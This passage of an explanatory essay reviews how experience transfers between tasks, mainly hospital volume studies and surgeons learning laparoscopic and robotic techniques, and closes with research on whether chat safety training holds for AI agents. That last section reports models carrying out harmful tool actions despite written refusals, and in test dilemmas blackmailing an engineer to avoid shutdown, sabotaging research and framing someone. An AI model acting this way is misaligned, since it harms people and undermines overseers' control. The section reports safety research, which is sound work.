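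The statistical method also matters. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality* analyzed 2008 data on 261,412 patients from the same American database, covering four of the five procedures in the study by Allareddy and colleagues. Its model accounted for patients at the same hospital sharing surgeons and wards, and let the effect of volume follow a curve instead of jumping at a threshold. Volume did not significantly predict deaths for any of the four procedures.

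A null result like that is weak evidence that volume has no effect, particularly for common heart procedures, where the effect seems to be small. In *Volume-based referral for cardiovascular procedures in the United States*, the death rate for bypass patients was 3.85% at hospitals that did fewer than 450 bypasses a year and 3.51% at those that did more. If researchers using the same database can't agree whether an operation's own volume matters, they will find it even harder to measure the effect of another operation's volume.

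### Shared experience or shared resources

Even if the Ontario results are right, they don't show that experience with lung surgery helps a hospital treat pancreatic patients. Nurses who have looked after many lung patients may have learned to spot early signs of trouble after any big operation, which would be transfer. Alternatively, the hospital may have full-time intensive care specialists and doctors who can stop internal bleeding without another operation. Urbach and Baxter list such resources among the likely reasons for their results. These resources would help both groups of patients even if treating one group taught staff nothing about treating the other.

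If experience carries over, sending more lung surgery patients to a small hospital should gradually improve its results in pancreatic surgery. If a hospital's resources explain the better results, sending more patients will achieve little, and the money would be better spent on intensive care staff. The two explanations can also combine, since a hospital may be able to afford an intensive care unit only because it does many operations.

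Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem. A company that has launched many chatbots probably also has more money, more security engineers and better access to outside testers than a newcomer. Any of these could help it launch an agent safely, even if the chatbot launches taught it nothing useful.

Comparing complications with deaths is one way to separate the effects of practice from those of resources. A surgeon's skill should help prevent a leak or a bleed, while the rest of the hospital has more influence over whether the patient survives it. *Relative impact of surgeon and hospital volume* analysed 2,453 pancreatic operations by 490 surgeons at 138 American hospitals. Differences between surgeons accounted for 4.7% of the variation in complications, and differences between hospitals for 1.2%. For deaths within 30 days, the figures were 8.9% for surgeons and 9.8% for hospitals.

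Hospitals therefore seem to have more influence on whether patients survive complications than on whether they avoid them, as the resources explanation would predict. But experienced ward staff could produce the same pattern without special equipment. These percentages are also rough, because there were only about five operations per surgeon on average. Most of the variation was unrelated to either the surgeon or the hospital, so even someone who knew everything about both could not reliably predict which patients will die.

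Another way is to follow the same hospital as its volume changes. A teaching hospital with good intensive care has it whether it does 40 or 60 lung operations in a year, so better results in busier years are more likely to come from practice. Hamilton and Hamilton (1997) made this kind of comparison in *Estimating Surgical Volume–Outcome Relationships Applying Survival Models* and did not find the improvement that differences between hospitals would suggest. A hospital's volume may not change enough from year to year to reveal such an effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that practice explains most of the gap in results between large and small hospitals.

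The relationship also extends to illnesses that don't require an operation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat mostly with drugs, fluids and intensive care. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 17 studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 10% lower at hospitals that treated more sepsis patients. So a volume-outcome relationship need not involve manual skill. Staff can also get better at recognizing sepsis, though the finding doesn't separate their experience from the hospital's resources. Results varied widely between the studies, and in the raw totals a larger share of patients died at high-volume hospitals (25.6%) than at low-volume ones (22.4%). The pooled estimate compares hospitals within each study, while the totals also mix studies with very different death rates.

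### Which patients go where

Large hospitals may also have better results because they treat different patients. People well enough to travel to a distant city for surgery may be more likely to survive any operation. If so, a hospital that attracts such patients would have better results in both lung and pancreatic surgery, even without more experience or better equipment.

*The Effects of Focus on Performance* (KC and Terwiesch, 2011) studied focus, the degree to which an organization concentrates on one kind of work, using data on heart patients in California. It measured focus at three levels: the whole hospital, the unit within it, and the path patients follow through treatment. At each level, more focus was associated with faster and better care.

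KC and Terwiesch checked whether focused hospitals were choosing patients who were easier to treat. According to an article from KC's business school, also called *The Effects of Focus on Performance* (2012), this selection seems to explain much of those hospitals' advantage. Studies of specialization that adjust only for what hospital records contain may therefore overstate the benefits of focus.

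Selection can also make a large general hospital look worse than it is. Corinna Wu, writing about the research in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, quotes KC's concern that if every hospital cherry-picks, the sickest patients may have nowhere to go except a large teaching hospital. In Ontario, selection could have biased the comparison in either direction, because high-volume hospitals may have had healthier patients who were able to travel or sicker patients sent by other hospitals.

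Patients have less choice of hospital in an emergency, as with hip fractures. In a type A aortic dissection, the body's main artery tears close to the heart, and patients need surgery quickly. *Hospital volume and outcomes of surgical repair in type A acute aortic dissection*, a 2025 study of 8,059 patients in one country, found that 29.3% of patients died in the quarter with the lowest hospital volumes and 19.6% in the quarter with the highest. After adjustment, every five additional operations a year was associated with 10% lower odds of death. A difference this large is hard to explain by patients choosing their hospital. Some selection remains, because only patients who survive the journey can be treated at a distant centre. The death rate was lowest, at 16.3%, in the second-busiest quarter.

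### Related specialties

If focus helps, one might expect work in other specialties to get in the way. In *Broadening Focus* (2012), Jonathan Clark and Robert Huckman asked whether that depends on which specialties they are. They studied how hospitals' specialization in heart care, and in areas of medicine related to it, affected the quality of care for heart patients. Slightly simplified, the question is about three coefficients:

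quality = b1 × heart focus + b2 × related focus + b3 × heart focus × related focus

Here b2 measures a direct benefit, which Clark and Huckman call a positive spillover. With such a spillover, a hospital that specializes in a related area would have better results with heart patients even without specializing in heart care. The last coefficient, b3, measures what they call a complementarity. If b3 is positive, a hospital gains more from specializing in heart care when it also specializes in the related area. They found that focus improved quality on average and found evidence of complementarities.

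Clerks at Shinsei Bank showed a similar pattern over the long run, when experience at other stages made experience at their usual stage more valuable. But hospital departments can complement each other without anyone learning from a related task. If a heart patient also has failing kidneys, for example, the heart surgeons may do better work because they can rely on the knowledge of colleagues in a good kidney unit.

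Departments can also affect one another through money and space. In *Economies of Scale and Scope in Hospitals*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020) studied how the volume of one service affects the cost of others, across specialties and between planned and emergency admissions. Their data follow every acute hospital trust in England over time (a trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals), so the effect of a change in volume can be separated from advantages that a trust has every year.

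Costs are a less direct measure of learning than deaths are. When a hospital admits more planned patients, it spreads the cost of its scanners over more people, so the cost of each emergency patient could fall even if nobody has learned anything. The cost could also rise if planned patients take up the beds and operating rooms that emergencies need. Neither effect would be much evidence about transfer, but shared resources can run short in other cases too. More lung operations could, in principle, leave a hospital with less intensive care for its pancreatic patients.

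### How broadly to count

All these results depend on which operations count towards a hospital's volume. In congenital heart surgery, which corrects defects children are born with, the 2015 review *Is there a relationship between surgical case volume and mortality* found that studies of single operations or conditions were more likely to detect an effect of volume than studies that grouped many together. This might be because experience with one defect doesn't help much with another, or because the studies of single operations mostly concerned dangerous ones, where experience can prevent more deaths.

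Newer research makes the pattern less clear. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* (2026), a Korean study, grouped operations broadly and still found a large effect. Patients at hospitals that did 17 or fewer operations a year had 3.7 times the odds of dying within 30 days as patients at busier hospitals. For the lowest-risk operations, 2.62% of patients died at the low-volume hospitals and 0.23% at the busier ones, while for the highest-risk operations the figures were 23.17% and 4.57%. A hospital that does 17 operations of many different kinds gets very little practice at any one kind, and it may not have a full specialist team either, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

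Results are also inconsistent for a single dangerous operation, the Norwood procedure, which rebuilds the circulation of babies born with an underdeveloped left side of the heart. *An updated systematic review of the impact of volume of surgery* (2026) includes a study in which doing ten more of these operations a year at a hospital was associated with 30% lower odds of death in hospital, after adjustment for how many the surgeon did. It also includes a study that followed patients for a median of 7.6 years and found no difference in survival by volume. Hospitals with more practice may prevent more deaths around the time of the operation without improving long-term survival.

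The most useful test of different ways to count a hospital's experience comes from aneurysm repair in England. Surgeons can do an open repair, in which they cut into the abdomen and sew in an artificial section of artery, or an endovascular repair, in which they pass a fabric-covered tube up through an artery in the groin. Tong, Aber and colleagues (2021), in *Volume–outcome relationships in open and endovascular repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm*, analysed 72,022 repairs done between 2006 and 2018. They first counted both kinds together and found that a hospital's total number of repairs predicted deaths after open repair but not after endovascular repair.

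The coefficients imply that 100 more repairs a year are associated with about 30% lower odds of death after a planned open repair. For planned endovascular repair, the estimate is 8% lower odds, ranging from roughly 24% lower to 10% higher, so a benefit is possible but probably smaller. Only 1.3% of patients died after a planned endovascular repair, compared with 5.2% after a planned open one, which leaves much less room for experience to reduce deaths.

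Tong and colleagues then counted the two kinds of repair separately. The table shows what their coefficients imply for 50 more repairs of each kind a year. A dagger again marks statistically significant results.

| Patients' repair | Odds of death with 50 more open repairs | Odds of death with 50 more endovascular repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned open | 28% lower† | 9% lower |
| Emergency open | 26% lower† | 12% lower† |
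| Planned endovascular | 17% lower | No change |
| Emergency endovascular | 15% lower† | 3% lower |

For patients having open surgery, each endovascular repair their hospital does appears to help a quarter to a half as much as each open repair. That resembles the weak transfer between heart operations in Massachusetts, but Tong and colleagues used a separate model for each count. Hospitals that do many endovascular repairs may also do many open ones, and the second column may partly reflect this.

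In the bottom two rows, surprisingly, deaths after endovascular repair were more closely related to the number of open repairs than to the number of endovascular ones. This resembles the finding in Ontario that deaths after pancreatic surgery were related to the volume of lung surgery. Only one of these four estimates is significant, and Tong and colleagues tested 20 combinations of volume and patient group, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, knowledge of open surgery may help when an endovascular repair goes wrong, or hospitals that do many open repairs may be better equipped because they need to be.

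Intensive care is an obvious possible explanation for why hospital volume mattered. Half of the patients who had a planned open repair spent at least two days in critical care, while the typical endovascular patient spent none. Volume mattered most for the open-repair patients, who depended most on the rest of the hospital. After emergency open repair, the median time in critical care was 66 hours in the fifth of cases with the highest hospital volumes and 52 hours in the fifth with the lowest. Busy hospitals may have had more beds and staff, although some patients may have stayed longer only because they survived. Open repair is also harder to do by hand, so practice could also explain why volume mattered most for those patients.

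The number of English hospitals doing aneurysm repairs fell from 136 to 68 during the study, and most planned repairs became endovascular. Open surgery remained the main treatment for burst aneurysms, so surgical teams are getting less planned practice at the operation they need in an emergency. If the benefit of volume comes from intensive care, concentrating all repairs in fewer hospitals could protect patients with burst aneurysms. But if it comes from practice at open surgery, a hospital could do hundreds of endovascular repairs a year and still become worse at saving these patients.

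## Surgeons taking up a new technique

When English hospitals moved from open to endovascular aneurysm repair, their surgeons had much related experience but, at first, no focal experience. This happens whenever a new technique replaces one that surgeons already do well. Kc and Staats could not determine from their records how much earlier training helped with a surgeon's first few beating-heart bypasses, but simulator trials can measure such benefits. Records of surgeons' first patients are harder to interpret than simulator results, but they include serious injuries, which simulator trials do not.

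### What the surgeon's hands have to relearn

In open surgery, a surgeon looks directly at the organs and can feel them with her fingers. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, she passes long, narrow instruments through small cuts in the abdomen and watches a camera image on a screen. Each instrument pivots where it enters the body, so she has to move her hand to the right to move the tip to the left. Surgeons call this reversal the fulcrum effect. She also has to judge depth from a flat picture, and her hands never touch the tissue. In *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, Gibbs and Auerbach consider the loss of touch the main reason the technique is hard to learn.

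In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves controls, and the robot's instruments copy her movements inside the patient. This removes the fulcrum effect and gives her back the use of her wrists, but she has even less sense of touch than in laparoscopy.

Sundelin, Paltved and colleagues (2022), in *The transferability of laparoscopic and open surgical skills to robotic surgery*, point out that robotic surgery resembles open surgery far more than laparoscopic surgery does, in what the surgeon sees and in how freely she can move. If only shared elements mattered, we might expect open surgeons to adapt to the robot more easily than laparoscopic surgeons, but the limited evidence on open surgeons does not support that prediction so far.

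### Simulator trials

*Laparoscopic but not open surgical skills can be transferred to robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidt, Fan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 26 studies. Laparoscopic skill improved overall scores on the robot by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.62) and speed by 0.62 (0.33 to 0.91). Skill on the robot also improved overall scores in laparoscopy, by 0.66. Schmidt and colleagues found no transfer from open surgery to the robot, but had little data on it.

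The individual studies look contradictory. *Transfer of open and laparoscopic skills to robotic surgery* (Chahal, Aydın and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 studies, nine of them randomized. Of the 24 that tested whether laparoscopic skill transferred to robotic tasks outside the operating room, nine found no transfer. Small samples could explain much of this disagreement. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, a trial with 20 people in each group would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

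Chahal and colleagues judged only two of the 29 studies to have a low risk of bias. In one, Thomaier and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 40 medical students to practise moving pegs on a laparoscopic or a robotic simulator. The laparoscopic group cut its average time on the robotic task from 167 to 120 seconds, though the students who had practised on the robotic simulator ended up faster and better. The study had no untrained group, so some of the laparoscopic group's gain may have come from taking the test a second time.

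The other was a trial by Davila and colleagues (2017), which did have an untrained group. Nine surgical trainees had four hours of laparoscopic practice and ten had four hours on a robotic simulator. When they tied knots with a real robot, the laparoscopic group's scores rose by 82 points and the simulator group's by 41. Oddly, practice at a related task raised scores more than practice at the task itself. Perhaps the laparoscopic trainees learned more because they handled real rather than virtual thread, but with so few people, much of the gap could also be due to chance.

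Ten of the studies found that laparoscopic skill helped most with difficult tasks such as suturing. One explanation is that laparoscopic surgeons have spent years guiding needles, whereas almost anyone can move a peg. Another, suggested by Chahal and colleagues, is that participants often did the easy tasks first and may have used them to unlearn habits such as correcting for the fulcrum effect. If so, the pattern would come from the order of the tasks, and a laparoscopic surgeon who began with a difficult task might do worse than the surgeons in these studies did.

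Only two of the simulator studies tested open surgeons. Cumpanas and colleagues (2017) found that ten trainees with only open experience scored about the same as 15 medical students at moving pegs, but significantly better at suturing. On two of the three tasks, the trainees moved the instruments over a wider space than the students, which the researchers attributed to the hand movements of open surgery. Kowalewski and colleagues (2018) tested 62 people and found no benefit from open or laparoscopic experience, and novices beat experts at threading rings. The experts may have had less video game experience, which studies of this kind record inconsistently.

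### Signs of harm

Earlier experience can improve a trainee's average performance and still leave her with a dangerous habit. Leijte, De Blaauw and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of the robot assisted and laparoscopic suturing learning curves*, had 43 people practise a suture up to 20 times on each simulator they used. Sixteen novices practised laparoscopy before the robot, and ten did the reverse. The other 17 already had clinical experience of laparoscopy and used only the robot. On the robot, the novices who had practised laparoscopy first took 163 seconds on average, compared with 193 for those who had not. The experienced group took 157, so a few hours on a laparoscopic simulator reduced the time nearly as much as clinical experience did.

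But the novices who had practised laparoscopy let the needle out of view for longer. On their ninth attempt with the robot, it was off the screen for 5.1 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other novices. The difference was statistically significant on three attempts. A surgeon who can neither see the needle nor feel what it touches could injure a patient. The longer time out of view would be negative transfer in the strict sense, though only in one part of the task. The evidence is weaker than a properly randomized trial would provide, because the researchers assigned novices to whichever simulator was free.

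*Crossover-effects in technical skills between laparoscopy and robot-assisted surgery* (Hardon, Willuth and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger apparent harm from switching to a robot, but earlier laparoscopic practice seems to have helped experts, or at least warmed them up. Sixty people tied surgical knots six times with laparoscopic instruments and six times with a robot, in one order or the other. Experts who started with laparoscopy typically took 44 seconds on their last laparoscopic attempt and 84 seconds on their first robotic one, but experts who started with the robot took 110 seconds on their first attempt. By their third robotic attempt, the experts who started with laparoscopy took only 50 seconds.

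Surgeons with intermediate experience increased their peak force on the tissue from 5.1 to 9.1 newtons between their first and third attempts with the robot. Too much force can tear tissue, but this increase could be due to chance. Hardon and colleagues made 30 comparisons between those attempts and found two statistically significant differences, when one or two would be expected by chance alone.

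Their data show a more likely case of negative transfer in the other direction, from the robot to laparoscopy. Novices who had just used the robot took 274 seconds on their first laparoscopic attempt, while novices who started with laparoscopy took 205. The fulcrum effect could explain this, since the robot lets people move their hands naturally and laparoscopy requires them to reverse their movements. However, the groups were small and not fully randomized, and Leijte and colleagues found that robotic practice made novices faster at laparoscopy.

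A trial by Zihni and colleagues (2016), which Chahal and colleagues also reviewed, randomized whether participants used laparoscopic instruments or the robot first. Among 26 people new to the robot, those who cut out a pattern with laparoscopic instruments first made 1.86 errors per attempt when they repeated the task with the robot, compared with 1.03 for those who used the robot first. The order made no difference to moving pegs or suturing. Laparoscopic practice can therefore probably worsen performance with the robot on particular tasks, even though it helps on average.

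Simulator studies mostly cover the first few attempts, when a head start is easiest to see. It is less clear how long the head start lasts or whether patients benefit. Eddib and colleagues (2013) found that surgeons with experience of laparoscopic hysterectomy took 121 minutes to perform the robotic version, while those without it took 174 minutes, but blood loss and length of stay did not differ significantly. In South Korea, Kim and colleagues (2014) compared the first 100 robotic rectal cancer operations of two surgeons. The surgeon who had done fewer than 30 laparoscopic operations was faster than the one who had done more than 300, but the more experienced surgeon's patients went home four days sooner. Because the study compared only two surgeons, any difference between them could explain either result.

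The European Society of Coloproctology (2024), in its guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery, cites a comparison of surgeons with and without laparoscopic experience, but the second group had too few patients for the difference to be reliable. Problems where the surgeon had joined the bowel occurred in 9.6% of 628 patients whose surgeons had laparoscopic experience, and in one of the 34 patients (2.9%) whose surgeons had none. If the true rate were 9.6% in both groups, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing one case or none among the 34.

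### Gallbladders and bile ducts

Around 1990, surgeons who had for years removed gallbladders through a large incision began to do it laparoscopically, often after a two- or three-day course. The surgeon has to cut the small duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and must above all avoid injuring the main duct, because repairing it may require another operation. Morgenstern and colleagues (1995), in *Continuing Hazards of the Learning-Curve in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of this injury at less than 0.2% in open surgery and three or four times as high in laparoscopic surgery.

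The Southern Surgeons Club (1991), in *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies*, recorded which patients suffered these injuries. Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, later analysed 8,839 operations by 55 of the club's surgeons and modelled the risk of injury at each point in a surgeon's experience. The table shows their results alongside those of a Belgian survey by Gigot and colleagues (1997), which Gibbs and Auerbach cite.

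| Experience with the laparoscopic operation | Bile duct injuries |
|---|---|
| A surgical group's first 13 patients (1991) | 2.2% |
| The group's later patients (1991) | 0.1% |
| A surgeon's first operation (1995, predicted) | 1.7% |
| A surgeon's 50th operation (1995, predicted) | 0.17% |
| Belgian surgeons, fewer than 50 operations (1997) | 1.3% |
| Belgian surgeons, after that (1997) | 0.35% |

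These rates come from very few injuries. The 1991 study had seven and, judging from the published percentages, six were among the first 270 or so patients and one was among the other 1,250. Moore and Bennett's study included 15 injuries, by 13 surgeons. The size of the early risk is uncertain, but all three studies found it was several times higher than the later risk.

Thousands of hours of open surgery did not protect a surgeon's first laparoscopic patients from this injury. Her knowledge of anatomy must have helped somewhat, but she had learned to recognize the ducts by looking at them directly and feeling them. Gibbs and Auerbach report that studies traced the errors to problems of sight and perception when surgeons work through the equipment. Some of those problems persist after the learning curve, since Belgian surgeons with more than 100 operations still injured ducts.

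Experience with open surgery helped when the new technique failed. In the 1991 study, surgeons switched to open surgery in 4.7% of patients, most often because inflammation kept them from identifying the anatomy. Four of the seven bile duct injuries were simple tears, which the surgeons repaired after switching. But their skill at repairing ducts carried over better than their ability to tell that something had gone wrong. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Deziel et al., 1993) surveyed American hospitals about 77,604 operations and found that surgeons had discovered half of the bile duct injuries only after the operation.

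Anyone judging the new technique by its overall results would have missed that a rare but serious injury had become more common. In the 1991 study, 5.1% of patients had some complication, compared with 6% to 21% in published reports of open surgery, and most patients were probably better off.

A risk of 1.7% in the first operation is more than eight times the open rate, but it would show negative transfer only if surgeons without open experience did better. *The laparoscopic learning curve* (Lekawa, Shapiro and colleagues, 1995) offers the nearest comparison. According to Gibbs and Auerbach, it compared fully trained surgeons with chief residents, who had done far fewer operations. For patients without acute inflammation, the trained surgeons took 144 minutes and the residents 114. Each group injured one bile duct, although the residents had more patients with acute inflammation (33% against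 9%). Residents usually have a senior surgeon beside them, which may have helped, and one injury in each group is too few to compare. The study gives no sign that long experience of open surgery helped, but it does not show that it hurt.

Practice is the most likely reason injuries became rarer, but there may be others. Instruments improved in those years, surgeons learned from one another's accidents, and some who started badly may have given up. On the other hand, surgeons tend to choose easy patients for their first attempts, which would make the early risk look lower than it was. The best evidence that practice itself matters is a Japanese study by Yamashita and colleagues (1994), which Gibbs and Auerbach describe. Eight surgeons did ten supervised laparoscopic operations as part of their training, and another eight had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, 0.5% of the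 first group's patients had major complications, compared with 2% of the second group's. The surgeons reported their own complications, and there is no indication that they were assigned to the two groups at random.

Gibbs and Auerbach also claim that skill in one laparoscopic operation does not carry over to others. Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 operations to become proficient at removing gallbladders. Most already had that experience when they took up laparoscopic fundoplication, an operation for acid reflux, and they still needed 25 to 30 operations to become proficient. But fundoplication may be harder, and without gallbladder experience they might have needed 50. We can conclude from these numbers only that transfer was incomplete.

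### Replacing heart valves through a catheter

To replace a diseased aortic valve surgically, a surgeon opens the chest, stops the heart and sews in a new valve. In the catheter procedure, doctors push a folded valve up through an artery, usually from the groin, and open it inside the old one while the heart beats. Surgeons' experience of choosing patients, caring for them in intensive care and dealing with complications should be useful in both. Skill at sewing doesn't help with steering a catheter by X-ray, which is closer to what cardiologists do when they open blocked arteries. Surgeons and cardiologists often do the procedure together, each contributing a different part of the related experience.

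*The Relation between Volume and Outcome* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of both procedures. For catheter replacement, the odds of dying in hospital or within 30 days were 0.43 times as high at high-volume hospitals as at low-volume ones (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). For surgical replacement, they were 0.73 times as high (0.71 to 0.74). In each case, volume means the hospital's volume of that same procedure.

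Hospitals that offer catheter replacement usually do valve surgery too, partly because a surgeon may have to open the chest if the catheter procedure goes wrong. So the low-volume catheter hospitals probably had experience treating valves, yet their patients had more than twice the odds of dying. This suggests that surgical experience was at best a partial substitute for catheter experience. Surgical experience may still have helped. Testing this would require comparing hospitals that did the same number of catheter procedures but different numbers of surgical ones. Hospital totals also don't show whether the important experience was the surgeon's, the cardiologist's or the ward's.

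Even that comparison could mislead if better hospitals adopted the new procedure first. Braasch, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Aortic Valve Outcomes With Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Hospital Status*, studied American Medicare patients who had valve surgery between 2021 and 2023. Within 30 days, 7.3% of patients at hospitals without a catheter programme had died, compared with 5% at hospitals with one. Learning to place valves by catheter is unlikely to have made surgeons that much better at sewing them in. More likely, stronger hospitals were quicker to set up catheter programmes, or hospitals with both options sent their frailest patients for the catheter procedure and operated on the rest. If stronger hospitals also do more valve surgery, surgical volume would predict good catheter results even if no skill carried over from surgery.

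Hospitals that use a new technique unusually often sometimes have worse results. *Association between institutional procedural preference and in-hospital outcomes in laparoscopic surgeries* (Miyata, Mori and colleagues, 2018) used Japanese records to estimate how many of each hospital's patients would normally have had laparoscopic rather than open surgery. Compared with hospitals closer to the expected rate, those that used laparoscopy at least twice as often as expected had odds of death 1.83 times as high for removal of part of the stomach and 1.79 times as high for removal of the right side of the colon. The study adjusted for patients' risk and hospital volume.

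Hospitals may need to select patients more carefully. A surgeon who knows which patients can survive open surgery may still have to learn which are suitable for laparoscopic surgery. Other differences between the hospitals could also explain the deaths, because the hospitals decided for themselves how enthusiastically to take up the technique.

### The same training, different speeds

Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, studied 16 hospitals that took up the same new technique, operating on the heart through a small incision instead of opening the chest in the usual way. The hospitals had similar preparation, including the same three-day course for every team. *Disrupted Routines*, by Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, describes all 16 departments as top-tier, with excellent results.

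The researchers analysed operation times for 660 patients and found that times fell faster at some hospitals than at others. *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary by the publisher, INFORMS, gives estimates adjusted for differences between cases. By the 40th operation, the fastest hospital needed 143 minutes and the slowest 305. By the 50th, the fastest needed 132 minutes and the average hospital 220. Yet the fastest hospital had been slower than average for its first seven operations, so a comparison after the first week or two would not have identified it.

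At that community hospital, which did 1,200 heart operations a year, the surgeon chose people who had worked well together before. The team talked to other departments before its first operation, and the people who had gone on the course did the first 15 operations together. One of the slowest hospitals was a famous academic centre that chose its team mostly by who was available. One of the four people trained for the core team missed the first operation, and the staff did not meet to discuss cases beforehand. Its surgeon said he tried "to do something new on every case". Variety can help people who have already done a task many times, but this team had not yet repeated the basic version.

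The surgeons presumably brought their knowledge of the heart and their suturing skill to the new operation. The team's way of working was harder to carry over. In conventional heart surgery everyone has a fixed role and knows what comes next, whereas the new technique gave the surgeon's colleagues more to do. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2000), in *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams*, drew on 165 interviews and concluded that the precision of the old routines was a barrier, because teams had to relearn how to work together. This resembles interference in an individual, except that a nurse can't abandon the old habit until the surgeon does too.

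It is less certain that stable teams caused the faster learning. The two hospitals are extreme cases, and it is easy to find reasons for a hospital's success once you know it did well. A surgeon who chooses a team carefully is probably careful about other things too, and those could also have sped up learning. The experiment with reshuffled Go teams supports the explanation, but it tested a board game rather than surgery. The estimates for the 50th operation are also rough, because the hospitals averaged only 41 patients each.

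The study shows that, among excellent hospitals, a strong record in the old technique is a poor predictor of how fast a hospital will learn the new one. It included no mediocre hospitals, so it can't show whether excellent ones learn faster. It also measured time, not deaths or injuries.

### How credentialing rules count earlier experience

Hospitals decide which operations each surgeon may do, which is called credentialing or granting privileges. After several deaths and complications in laparoscopic gallbladder surgery, New York State issued guidelines on which surgeons hospitals should allow to perform it. Moore and Bennett suggested that hospitals might require surgeons to get past the initial learning curve first. Surgeons can do that only by operating on patients, so the practical way to follow this advice is to supervise their early operations. Gibbs and Auerbach describe the usual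 sequence, in which a surgeon takes a course with practice on animals, assists a colleague, operates under supervision on carefully selected patients, and then works alone.

Under such rules, earlier experience prepares a surgeon for training but doesn't replace it. According to Gibbs and Auerbach, for example, a surgeon qualified to remove gallbladders laparoscopically still needs separate training before removing part of a colon that way. They add that most such guidelines are based more on common sense and clinical experience than on rigorous evidence, and that nobody knows how much the guidelines influence hospitals' decisions.

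The evidence for requiring extra training is suggestive. In a 1993 survey by See and colleagues, urologists who began laparoscopic surgery after a two-day course and had no further training were three times as likely to report at least one complication as those who sought more training. But those who sought more may have been more cautious to begin with.

For robotic surgery, Schmidt and colleagues recommend combining laparoscopic and robotic training and credentialing, because each skill helps with the other. They would not require experience in open surgery first. Chahal and colleagues want all surgeons to practise both basic and advanced tasks on the robot, whatever their experience. These recommendations are compatible, since an experienced laparoscopic surgeon could finish the same course sooner. Skipping the basic tasks would save her a little time, but those may be the tasks that help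 her unlearn the fulcrum effect.

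## Whether safety training in conversation holds when AI models act as agents

Safety training teaches an AI model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, and developers have done most of it in conversation. Researchers test whether it holds in agentic work by giving the trained model tools and a multi-step task, then scoring its conduct both there and in chat. The results show how different the two jobs are for the model and whether fixes developed for chat still work, but not what a developer's staff learned from launching chatbots.

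Many studies only compare how a model behaves in conversation with how it behaves as an agent, which doesn't show how much safety training in conversation helped. To measure that, researchers also need to run the agent tests on a version of the model without that training.

### The same request with and without tools

In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models with tools, and other researchers tested chat-trained models as browser agents. Those models are now several generations old. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses a more careful design, posing each harmful request once as plain chat and twice with tools available. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat, but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools. Because the requests are matched, different kinds of harm can't explain the gap.

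The researchers also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that accompanies written refusals. Tools suppressed this pattern, but that explained only part of the failure, so strengthening the pattern may not be enough to solve the problem. The researchers consider it more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it.

A model can write a refusal and take the harmful action anyway. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the harmful tool calls they made, 33.6% came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. Someone who scored only the text, as in a chat evaluation, would have counted about a third of these failures as successes.

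Some of the gap may come from the software around the model. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 at first refused none of the harmful agent tasks. They refused over 90% once the researchers added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose. GPT-4o still completed 93% of harmless tasks, and GPT-5 completed 99%. The initial zero is partly due to the set-up, which gave the agents no explicit way to refuse. The harm scores are therefore more informative than the refusal rates. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. This resembles Gick and Holyoak's experiment, in which most people could use the fortress story once they were given a hint that it was relevant.

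Scores from separate chat and agent tests are harder to compare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 99.78% of harmful chat requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that the same model refused 88.39% of malicious tasks on a computer, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, refused 88.34%. Giving the model tools may have caused the 11-point gap, or the computer tasks may have been harder to recognize as malicious.

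### What was missing from the chat training

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models did this. The vast majority of Anthropic's safety training data for these models consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for conversation.

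The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, though they also considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded bad conduct. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied partly to the Claude character.

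*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), another Anthropic study, had found a similar split. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat, but misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried different remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

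| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, where the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Chats where the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same chats, without a final rewrite of the AI's answers | 19% |

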